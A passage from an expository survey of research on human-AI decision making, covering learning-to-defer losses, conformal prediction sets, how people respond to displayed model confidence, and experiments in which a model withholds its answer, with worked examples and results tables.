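Real models can represent only some functions, and Bayes-consistency does not guarantee finding the best of those. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a test in which the human is perfect in one region and a straight line separates the classes everywhere else. A linear classifier paired with a linear router (the part that decides who answers, which the literature calls a rejector) could make no errors, but none of the earlier methods they tried found a good pair.

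The 2020 formula suggests why. When the expert is right, the loss falls if the correct label gets a larger share and also if deferral does. The two compete for a total of 1, so the best compromise is half each, and the loss cannot go below 2 log 2, or about 1.4. Training therefore keeps adjusting the classifier to fit cases that the expert could have handled. Mozannar and colleagues proposed another loss, RealizableSurrogate:

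−2 log (q(y) + r × q(defer))

This approaches zero when the two shares together approach 1, however they are split. If the expert is right, the classifier no longer has to be right too. The new loss is realizable-consistent, meaning that if some model of the chosen type would give the team zero errors, minimising the loss finds one. The proof requires a type of model whose scores developers can multiply by any constant, which includes linear models and many neural networks.

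Finding the minimum can still be hard. Assuming that NP and RP are different classes of computational problems, as most researchers believe, Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair noticeably better than a coin flip, even when a perfect linear pair exists. Without deferral, standard methods efficiently find a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists. For moderately sized problems, the researchers use an exact search, which also lets an organisation add constraints such as equal error rates across demographic groups.

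The 2023 paper did not settle whether RealizableSurrogate was also Bayes-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is. The 2024 paper also found losses with both properties for more general costs, including a fee for consulting the expert, so an organisation can add back the review cost from Chow's rule and keep both guarantees.

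Both guarantees apply at the minimum of the loss, which training on limited data may not reach. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) cites recent work in which consistent losses still fitted the data poorly.

### What the router cannot see

A better loss does not help if the router lacks the necessary information. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router built on an estimate of human accuracy makes the best choices only if the estimate separates the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. The estimate can be wrong about some cases, but it cannot average over a group that contains both kinds.

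Suppose a model is 80% confident about each patient in a group. A doctor has treated half of these patients for years and is right about 95% of them, but is right about only 60% of the others. The doctor's average is 77.5%, so a router that cannot tell which patients the doctor has treated leaves every patient to the model, and the team is right 80% of the time. If the router could send the doctor's own patients to the doctor and the rest to the model, accuracy would be 87.5%.

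In this example, the hospital could give the router a list of each doctor's patients. But often the useful knowledge is something the doctor noticed in the room and no system recorded. Nalisnick and colleagues show that no router can avoid the resulting loss in that case. They also point out that a router detailed enough to capture everything the human knows might make the human unnecessary.

### Deferral without training on the experts

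Learning to defer requires examples with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. A rule based on conformal prediction needs far fewer. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels instead of one label, and the system uses the size of the set to decide whether to defer.

To build the sets, a developer runs the model on a few hundred or thousand cases with known answers and records the probability it gave to each correct label. Suppose that in 90% of those cases the correct label had a probability of at least 20%. For a new case, the set then includes every label with at least 20%. A scan with probabilities of 85% and 15% gets one label, which the system accepts. A scan with 70% and 30% gets both labels and goes to a person. If the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the set contains the correct label about 90% of the time. The exact method adds a small correction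 for the number of old cases.

Conformal prediction's guarantee that 90% of its prediction sets contain the correct label is an average over all cases, including the deferred ones. If the system accepts only half the cases, the 10% of failures could all be among them, and then a fifth of the automated answers would be wrong. The guarantee can also hold while the system misses nearly every case of a rare class. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets with rare classes, including a set of card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent. Prediction sets that always left out "fraud" would be right for 99.83% of those transactions. On the most unbalanced data, the prediction sets contained the correct label for under 1% of the rare cases.

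Calculating a separate cut-off for each class fixes this. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it raised the average share of rare cases whose set contained the correct label by 61.7 percentage points. More cases may then have two plausible labels, and each of those cases needs a review. They calculate a break-even fee for a review by dividing the saving in error costs by the share of cases deferred. If deferral reduces the cost of errors on 1,000 cases from 100 to 40 and sends 200 cases to people, it lowers the total cost as long as each review costs less than 0.30. The formula assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so the real break-even fee is lower.

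### Several experts

With several experts, the system has to decide whether to defer a case and to whom. The basic rule is to choose the model or the expert with the lowest expected cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the consistent losses to this setting. They cover joint training and a two-stage version that keeps an existing model fixed and trains only the router. The two-stage version suits an organisation that uses a model it cannot retrain.

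*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal sets to choose which expert should receive a case. If the set for a skin lesion contains melanoma and mole, the system sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those two apart, even if that expert's overall record is mediocre.

Bary and colleagues compared this with trained routers on everyday photographs and on skin lesions. The table shows the results for one of the three neural networks they tested, with the most accurate trained router on each dataset.

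| Arrangement | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: deferred | Skin lesions: accuracy | Skin lesions: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Trained router | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Conformal sets | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

The trained router needed 50,000 labels from each expert for the photographs and 8,000 for the skin lesions, while the conformal method needed 1,500 and 840, respectively. On the photographs, the trained router was slightly more accurate, but it deferred every image and so saved no human work. On the skin lesions, it deferred much less, partly because its training had also improved the classifier.

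When Bary and colleagues reduced the number of labels for the photographs, the best trained router needed between 11,000 and 18,000 labels per expert to reliably beat the conformal method. The conformal method assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases of a class, so it would miss, for example, that a dermatologist is less accurate on one skin tone. A trained router can learn such differences if the data contain them.

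### Limited human time

Experts can review only so many cases, so Mozannar and colleagues add a cap on the share that the router may defer and minimise team errors within it. Under a cap, the router should defer the cases where the person improves most on the model. Suppose a model gets 60% of one group of 100 cases right and a person would get 65%. In a second group of 100, the model gets 80% right and the person would get 98%. If the person has time for only 100 cases, deferring the first group, where the model is less confident, gives 65 + 80 = 145 right answers. Deferring the second gives 60 + 98 = 158, because the person adds 18 right answers there and only 5 in the first group.

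The cap on deferrals applies to the average rate, so the rate can still exceed it on a given day. A router that defers 20% of cases over a year may defer 40% on the morning after a software update, leaving staff half as long for each case. Some of the methods that Bary and colleagues survey deal with workload more directly. One assigns cases within each expert's capacity and weights some kinds of error more heavily than others.

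### Sending information along with the case

The methods so far treat an expert's information as fixed. Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose both the expert and what additional information to give them, such as retrieved documents or further details of a suspicious payment. They call this information "advice", although it need not be a recommendation. The system must choose before it sees the information, and each expert and source can carry a fee.

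For each expert, the best rule finds the information source that gives the lowest expected total cost, with no source as one option. It then chooses the expert with the lowest of these costs. Suppose an error costs 1 and retrieving a patient's previous scan costs 0.03. A junior radiologist errs on 20% of scans without the previous scan and 7% with it, while a senior colleague errs on 12% without it and 11% with it. If their time costs the same, the rule chooses the junior with the previous scan, at a total cost of 0.10, over the senior without it, at 0.12. A router that compared them without the previous scan would choose the senior.

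One natural loss for training such a system multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of source, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that it can prefer the wrong expert. In their example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one version of the loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so it prefers the second. The first expert's high penalty with advice counts against it, even though the best choice doesn't use that advice.

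An alternative method estimates how often each option fails when a reference expert succeeds and when that expert fails. If the expert fails on 20% of cases, and an option fails on 10% of the cases where the expert succeeds and 60% of those where the expert fails, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The method can use training records with some sources missing. In tests on fact-checking and on a task where the system could buy more features, the version trained on complete records had the lowest average loss at every fee tested.

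### No free lunch

Learning to defer requires data on the human and the model together. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule such as following the more confident member can safely replace these data, even when the human and the model are both calibrated.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions where the goal is to get as many right as possible. Each member gives a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule with no randomness turns these probabilities alone into an answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same member, it will do worse than both members in some setting.

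An example adapted from their proof has 16 patients, of whom 13 are ill. The model cannot distinguish the three healthy patients from 12 of the ill ones, so it gives all 15 an 80% chance of illness. The doctor cannot distinguish the three healthy patients from the other ill patient, and gives those four a 25% chance. Both give every remaining patient a 100% chance, and both are perfectly calibrated.

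| Patients | Model's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Truth | Answer of the more confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 25% | Healthy | Ill |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Ill | Ill |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | Ill | Ill |

On the three healthy patients, the model is 80% confident of illness and the doctor 75% confident of health, so the team follows the model and is wrong each time. The model alone also makes three errors, and the doctor alone makes one. If we add 16 more patients with the roles reversed, each member makes four errors on the 32 patients, and the team makes six.

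The rule fails because calibration describes each member's estimates separately. Of the patients to whom the model gives an 80% chance of being ill, 80% are ill, but none of those to whom the doctor also gives 25% are. Anyone with records of both members' past estimates would notice this and answer "healthy". Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs such joint data or some other structure, for example members whose errors are independent. An 85% threshold on the model's confidence is also a fixed rule of this kind, so calibration alone cannot guarantee that selective automation beats even the weaker member.

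The theorem shows that bad settings exist but not how common they are. It does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers or to other ways of scoring. Under squared error, for example, averaging the two members' probabilities never scores worse than the weaker member would alone.

It also leaves one safe way to collaborate, in which one member decides by default and the other overrides only when its calibrated probability is exactly 0 or 1. Such an override is always right, whatever the first member knows. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to automated line calls in tennis. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the second member may be right far less often than that in the cases where the two disagree. Few models or people can justifiably be completely certain, so in practice the second member overrides only errors that are obvious to it, such as a scan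 filed under the wrong patient.

### The assumption of a fixed human

Nearly all of these methods treat the human as fixed. Mozannar and colleagues define the human as a fixed function from the available information to an answer, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) do the same for their expert. In practice, this means estimating human accuracy from answers people gave without the system and assuming they would answer the same way when the system defers a case to them.

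The usual test data build in this assumption. The photographs in Bary and colleagues' comparison came with labels from 2,571 people, who had each labelled 200 easy and hard images with no model involved. Those people had not labelled the training images, so the researchers generated answers for them from the patterns of human error. The skin lesion data had no human answers, so the researchers simulated all nine experts. These tests can show that a router finds the right expert for a case, but not how a dermatologist performs over an afternoon of only difficult lesions.

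People's accuracy could change when they receive only deferred cases, because they know that the model was unsure, lose the practice that easy cases give, and may have more or less time for each case. Training with Montreuil and colleagues' method also requires each expert's answer to the same case with and without the additional information. A fixed function can supply both answers, but a person who has already answered once may remember the case or stick to the first answer.

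Whether deferral is worthwhile can depend on the assumption that people are as accurate on deferred cases as they would be alone. In the invented workload, selective automation gets 910 cases right if the human gets 75% of the 200 deferred cases right, as assumed. If their accuracy on those cases fell to 60%, the team would get 760 + 120 = 880 right, the same as the model alone, and the organisation would be paying for 200 reviews with no gain in accuracy. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not decide quite as they would have alone when the model abstained, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. An organisation can instead measure how accurate its staff are under the design it plans to use and set the threshold from that. It would have to keep measuring after launch, and staff who see only deferred cases provide no evidence of how accurate they would be on the rest.

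## How people respond to a displayed confidence

When a model displays its confidence, the person decides whether to accept each answer, rather than having a threshold sort the cases for them. A radiologist who sees "bleeding, 92%" reads the number, compares it with their confidence in their own reading of the scan, and accepts or rejects the answer. They may misread the number, misjudge their own ability, or weigh the two badly. To separate these steps, experimenters usually ask participants for their own answer before showing them the model's.

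### Selective trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers used eight facts from US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, saw some information about the model, and chose whether their answer or the model's would count. A right final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2.

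Half the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Separately, half saw the model's answer, while the other half had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its answer. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands, which gave the model more hard cases than usual. The model was right on 75% of the sampled cases, and participants working alone were right on 65%.

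Without the confidence score, participants switched to the model about equally often at every confidence level. With it, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for people who could not see the model's answer. But the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

Both results can be true because following a model selectively beats always following it only if the person does better than the model on the cases where it is unsure. Suppose a person and a calibrated model answer 200 yes-or-no questions. The model is 90% confident on 100 of them and 60% confident on the rest. The person gets 80 of the first group right and 55 of the second. They disagree on 20 questions in the first group, where the model is right 15 times, and on 45 in the second, where it is right 25 times.

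If the person ignores confidence and switches to the model's answer in 60% of all disagreements, they get 86 of the confident cases and 58 of the uncertain ones right, for a total of 144. If they switch in 80% of the confident disagreements and 20% of the uncertain ones, they get 88 and 56 right, again 144 in total. They gain two right answers on the confident cases but lose two on the uncertain ones, where the model was still more accurate than the person despite its low confidence. In the second row of the table, the person gets 70 of the uncertain cases right, and the person and the model disagree on 40 uncertain cases, with the model right on 15 of those.

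| Person's accuracy on uncertain cases | Person alone | Model alone | Team, switching regardless of confidence | Team, switching selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 135 | 150 | 144 | 144 |
| 70% | 150 | 150 | 150 | 156 |

The participants in the census experiment were closer to the first row. They were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling these participants that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the second model was almost as accurate as the first (83% against 84% on ordinary data).

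### The person's own confidence

Someone who is justifiably 95% sure of their own answer has little reason to accept a different one from a model that is 70% sure. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used the same income task with 94 people, who rated their confidence in their own answer before they saw the model's answer. Fifty of them also saw the model's confidence, which was calibrated on the 20 cases in the test. They followed wrong answers less often than the other participants but also rejected right answers more often, and their accuracy was no better. The display seems to have made them more cautious in general but no better at telling right answers from wrong.

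When participants initially disagreed with the model, they made more final errors if they had been sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. People with worse-calibrated confidence also had higher rates of over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer on a case the model got wrong as over-reliance, even if the participant had given that answer from the start. People who were bad at the task would therefore score as over-reliant.

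Their later experiments are more persuasive because they were designed to change people's confidence. Some participants argued against their own answer, others could bet on theirs, and a third group got feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Arguing and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, although participants found arguing more demanding. When people then worked with the model again, calibrating their confidence reduced under-reliance and improved performance, but did not reduce over-reliance.

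### When the displayed number is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when an AI's displayed confidence is miscalibrated. In their first experiment, 126 people matched photographs to one of three cities, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

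| AI's average confidence | Participants who noticed it was too low or too high | Rate of adopting its advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 12 of 42 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 11 of 42 | 70% | 7.2 points |

Most people took the AI's displayed confidence at face value. When it was too high or too low by an average of ten points, this reduced the benefit they got from the advice by about two-fifths. They adopted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and rejected more right answers from the underconfident one.

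In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so the team did no better overall. Learning that the displayed confidence was wrong also lowered their trust in the AI's predictions, from 5.2 to 4.4 on the researchers' scale, even though the AI was 70% accurate in every group.

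This suggests that developers should correct a model's displayed confidence before anyone sees it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a correction changes what people do. In one task, 150 people rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, given a forecast chance of rain. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan before and after seeing the model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It did not noticeably change people's trust in the model or the correlation between its predictions and their actions.

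These results are compatible with the experiment with city photographs, because a correlation can stay the same even when decisions shift overall. For example, if a model adds ten points to every forecast, people may cancel more picnics but still be most likely to cancel on the days with the highest forecasts.

Nizri and colleagues did find a correction that tied actions more closely to predictions. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One version of the theory gives the perceived probability as:

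w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, people perceive a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The correction applies this curve in reverse, so the display shows about 90% when the calibrated probability is 79%. Adding this correction to recalibration significantly raised the correlation between predictions and actions in both tasks.

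A closer match between actions and predictions does not necessarily mean better decisions. The correction also displays a number that is no longer the model's real estimate, so a doctor who reads 90% literally, or copies it into a patient's record, will overstate the evidence. Still, Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people made more accurate final decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Overstating confidence could help people who would otherwise reject too much good advice, but it would harm those who already accept too much advice.

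### Learning to correct the number

People might learn to adjust for a misleading confidence score if they find out often enough whether the model was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 trials each. Participants watched moving dots for a second and saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

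With ordinary confidence scores, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. It rose from 55% to 87% when the scores were too high and from 62% to 88% when they were too low. A fourth group saw reversed scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Their average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never learned the reversal.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how a person converts the displayed confidence c into a belief v, the chance that the AI is right:

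log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, the person compares v with what happened and adjusts b and w. At the start, participants typically believed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. In the overconfident group, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. With these averages, a participant would at first believe any answer with confidence above about 25%, but by the end would believe only answers above about 65%. The best cut-off was 75%, so they had learned most of the correction.

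People in the photograph experiment mostly failed to notice when the AI was miscalibrated, and feedback may explain much of the difference from the dots task. The dots task was also unusually easy to learn from, since a perfect observer could have told whether the AI was right 97% of the time from its confidence alone. Participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. A radiologist has one, and may learn the true diagnosis months later or never. A loan officer who rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. People in such jobs get little chance to learn from experience how to correct the displayed confidence, and a model update can make what they have learned out of date.

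### Words and prediction sets

A model's uncertainty can be displayed as a percentage, a frequency or, with a language model, words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Zhang and colleagues used "times out of 10" because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Words may be easier to understand than numbers, but one reader may think "probably" means 60% and another 85%, and nobody can check whether the word is calibrated without first assigning it a value. Changing the format can also change the estimate, as it did in the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The experiments on income, photographs, rain and loans all displayed numbers, so their results may not apply to words.

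A system can also show a person the conformal prediction sets that it might otherwise use to decide when to defer. A larger set signals more doubt and lists the alternatives.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the type of a name in a sentence. For each task, one group worked without help, another always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets of varying size. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, 92% to 98% of the time depending on the task, and participants knew roughly how often.

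People with conformal sets were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three labels. The largest gains came when the set had a single label, so part of the benefit may come from shorter lists rather than from the signal of uncertainty. Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the right one, which suggests they relied on it sensibly.

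Even so, the model's single best answer was more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. On the photographs, people did better than the model even without help, but when the model was poor at recognising certain objects, such as batteries and blankets, its sets tended to make people less accurate on those objects than they were unaided. As in the income experiment, the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. The trial had no group that saw one answer with a confidence score, so it does not show whether a set works better than a score.

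### Offering a set or restricting the person to it

Cresswell and colleagues offered the prediction set as advice, and participants could choose any label. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a lenient version like this with a strict one, in which people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, people could select "Other" to pick a label outside the set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about images in 16 categories, and found that the strict version led to greater accuracy.

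Choosing a label outside the set is usually a mistake if the set is good. Suppose the set contains the right label in 950 of 1,000 cases. If someone chooses outside it in 100 of those 1,000 cases, the set contained the right label in at least 50 of them. People benefit from being allowed to leave the set only if they can recognise when it lacks the right label, which is the same difficult judgement they face with a confidence score. The strict version removes that judgement by requiring them to choose from the set.

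The designer must then choose how large to make the sets. Small sets are easier to choose from but omit the right answer more often, and the best balance depends on the people using them. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez find this balance by trying different settings on people and reusing each answer. If someone picks the right label from a set of four, the method assumes they would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, but in the experiment people were on average more likely to be right with smaller sets.

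Restricting people's choices can also help when they make a series of linked decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored each possible move, and the system allowed only moves that scored close enough to the best one. A single parameter set how close a move had to be, so the system could allow anything from one move to all of them. People using the system scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone. This is complementarity, although the margin over the agent is small.

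Restricting people to the set weakens oversight because they cannot choose the right answer when the set omits it, even though they see the case. If a set left out "fraud", which is a risk with rare classes, a fraud analyst restricted to it could not report even an obviously fraudulent payment. When the set is only offered, people can choose an answer outside it, but they also do so more often when the set already contains the right answer. A hospital could compromise by restricting staff to the set by default and letting them leave it if they give a reason, but neither experiment tested this design.

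### Delegating before seeing an answer

Most experiments show people the model's answer and ask what they want to do with it. People also decide whether to let a system act, before they know what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Its data cover 24 games, with 387 decisions about whether to let an agent act and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer.

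Players decided whether to delegate starter questions to their AI teammates, which would then answer alone. Anyone could interrupt a question to answer it, but a wrong interruption lost the team points and barred everyone on it from answering, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team muted its AI after it identified a figure in a colourful top hat as Willy Wonka, with 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ.

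Teams relied mostly on an AI's recent accuracy when deciding whether to mute it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AIs on. They got 79% of the benefit available to someone who knew in advance how each AI would perform. But 73% of mutings came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Anyone who supervises an automated system and can switch it off faces a similar problem, because the evidence that it is failing is often damage it has already done.

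For the adoption decisions, a team first agreed on its own answer to a bonus question. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have reached only 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementarity by a clear margin. They failed to adopt a right suggestion more often (3.9% of opportunities) than they gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7%). Fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also responded too little to the AI.

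Displayed confidence contributed little to the teams' success. When the people and the AIs disagreed, choosing by reported confidence was barely better than chance. An observer who coded recordings of the games found that decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for those based on the players' own knowledge. But the teams based only 2.2% of their revisions on confidence, so the 52.3% figure comes from few decisions. They may also have used confidence only when they had no other way to choose between answers.

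Confidence is likely to be a weak guide to who is right in a disagreement. Each agent produced its score in its own way, so scores from different agents were not comparable. For example, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, which was right, with 87%. Even a calibrated score can mislead when the person disagrees, as it did in the example adapted from Peng and colleagues.

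Teams relied much more on agreement, which accounted for 54.8% of their revisions. This usually helped, but when one AI repeated the team's own mistake, teams failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Teams improved with practice. When the AIs disagreed on the hardest questions, teams went from choosing the right one 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament.

The tournament's conditions favoured confidence displays. The players were experts and learned whether they were right after each question, and the question writers had looked for topics on which people and AIs have different weaknesses. The second row of the invented table describes such a team. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and there may be fewer questions on which people can help newer models.

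### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the display included the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

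That null result is weaker evidence than one from a randomised comparison, because the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and models. It also averages over good and bad confidence estimates. Results varied greatly between experiments, so displaying confidence could help in some settings and harm in others without changing the average. Still, the null result is consistent with the randomised income experiments, in which displayed confidence changed people's behaviour but not their accuracy.

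Which member was better alone mattered more. Teams beat both members when the human was better (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same procedure for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

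The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Measured against their better member working alone, teams did somewhat better with this feedback than without it (a difference in g of 0.34, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. But the result is consistent with the dots experiment and the quiz tournament, where feedback was immediate and people improved.

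The experiments end in mid-2023, so they cannot show how well people work with current systems. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed list of options, and few involved a model that writes a long answer, cites evidence and responds to questions. Some current models state their confidence about as well as a person does, which might make a display more useful. But models now outperform people on many more tasks, and the older teams fell furthest short of the model alone on tasks where it outperformed people. A later synthesis by the same researchers, covering experiments with generative AI, also found a shortfall. An organisation that compares a confidence display only with its unaided staff will therefore probably see an improvement, and may not notice that the model alone would have made fewer errors.

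## How people respond when the model withholds its answer

When a system withholds an uncertain answer, people don't have to interpret a low confidence score, but they still have to interpret the missing answer. They can ignore it and decide as they would have alone, as simulations of deferral usually assume, or they can treat it as evidence about the case.

A model's abstention can be evidence about the case. In the hospital data that Jabbour and colleagues used to set their model's cut-offs, 8% of patients had chronic lung disease. Suppose a calibrated model withheld its estimate whenever the chance of this disease was between 30% and 70%. A patient with no estimate would then have at least a 30% chance of having the disease, almost four times the average. A doctor who took the missing estimate as evidence against the disease would be wrong. Similarly, 46% of the Serengeti pictures that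 Bondi and colleagues' model deferred in test data contained an animal, compared with about 30% of all pictures. People who don't know such figures have to guess what an abstention means.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested what to show people when a model defers a picture to them. They asked 198 online participants to judge whether 80 pictures contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Each participant saw 20 pictures with the model's prediction, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

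| Participants' accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The paper gives exact figures only for the hidden predictions, and the other two figures can be calculated from the averages it reports. Telling people that the model had deferred raised their average accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while showing them its prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were statistically significant, though small for a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

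Bondi and colleagues think the message helped because people inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people spent on each picture, so this is a guess. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures also did better when they knew the model had deferred.

Showing the prediction did harm because people and the model tended to fail on the same pictures. Without the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Showing only the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. People already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so seeing those predictions had less room to help.

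This result depends on how often the withheld predictions are right. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right on exactly half, but in the test data it was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the net loss from showing the prediction would be only 0.7 points at that accuracy, and showing it would help if the model's accuracy were above 63%.

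Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found a similar imbalance. They asked 108 people to label phrases as describing a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from software. On ten ambiguous phrases, people were right 76% of the time when the software suggested the right label, 69% when it suggested nothing and 42% when it suggested the wrong one. On these figures, suggestions for ambiguous phrases would have to be right about 79% of the time for showing them to be better than withholding them. Yet 56% of the people who got wrong suggestions said that the suggestions had not influenced them. No group worked without software, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people respond to a withheld suggestion as they would to having no software at all.

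### Clinicians who knew that the model had abstained

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption of silence directly in a preregistered study. Each of the 259 clinicians treated nine patients, drawn from 45 cases based on real people. For each patient, they could choose any combination of antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease.

Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's scores and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of potentially harmful scores. Before continuing, clinicians who saw this message had to confirm that the model might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

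The table shows clinicians' decisions about the conditions for which the model's score was potentially harmful. The false-negative rate is the share of needed treatments they did not give, or of real conditions they did not diagnose. The false-positive rate is the share of absent conditions they treated or diagnosed.

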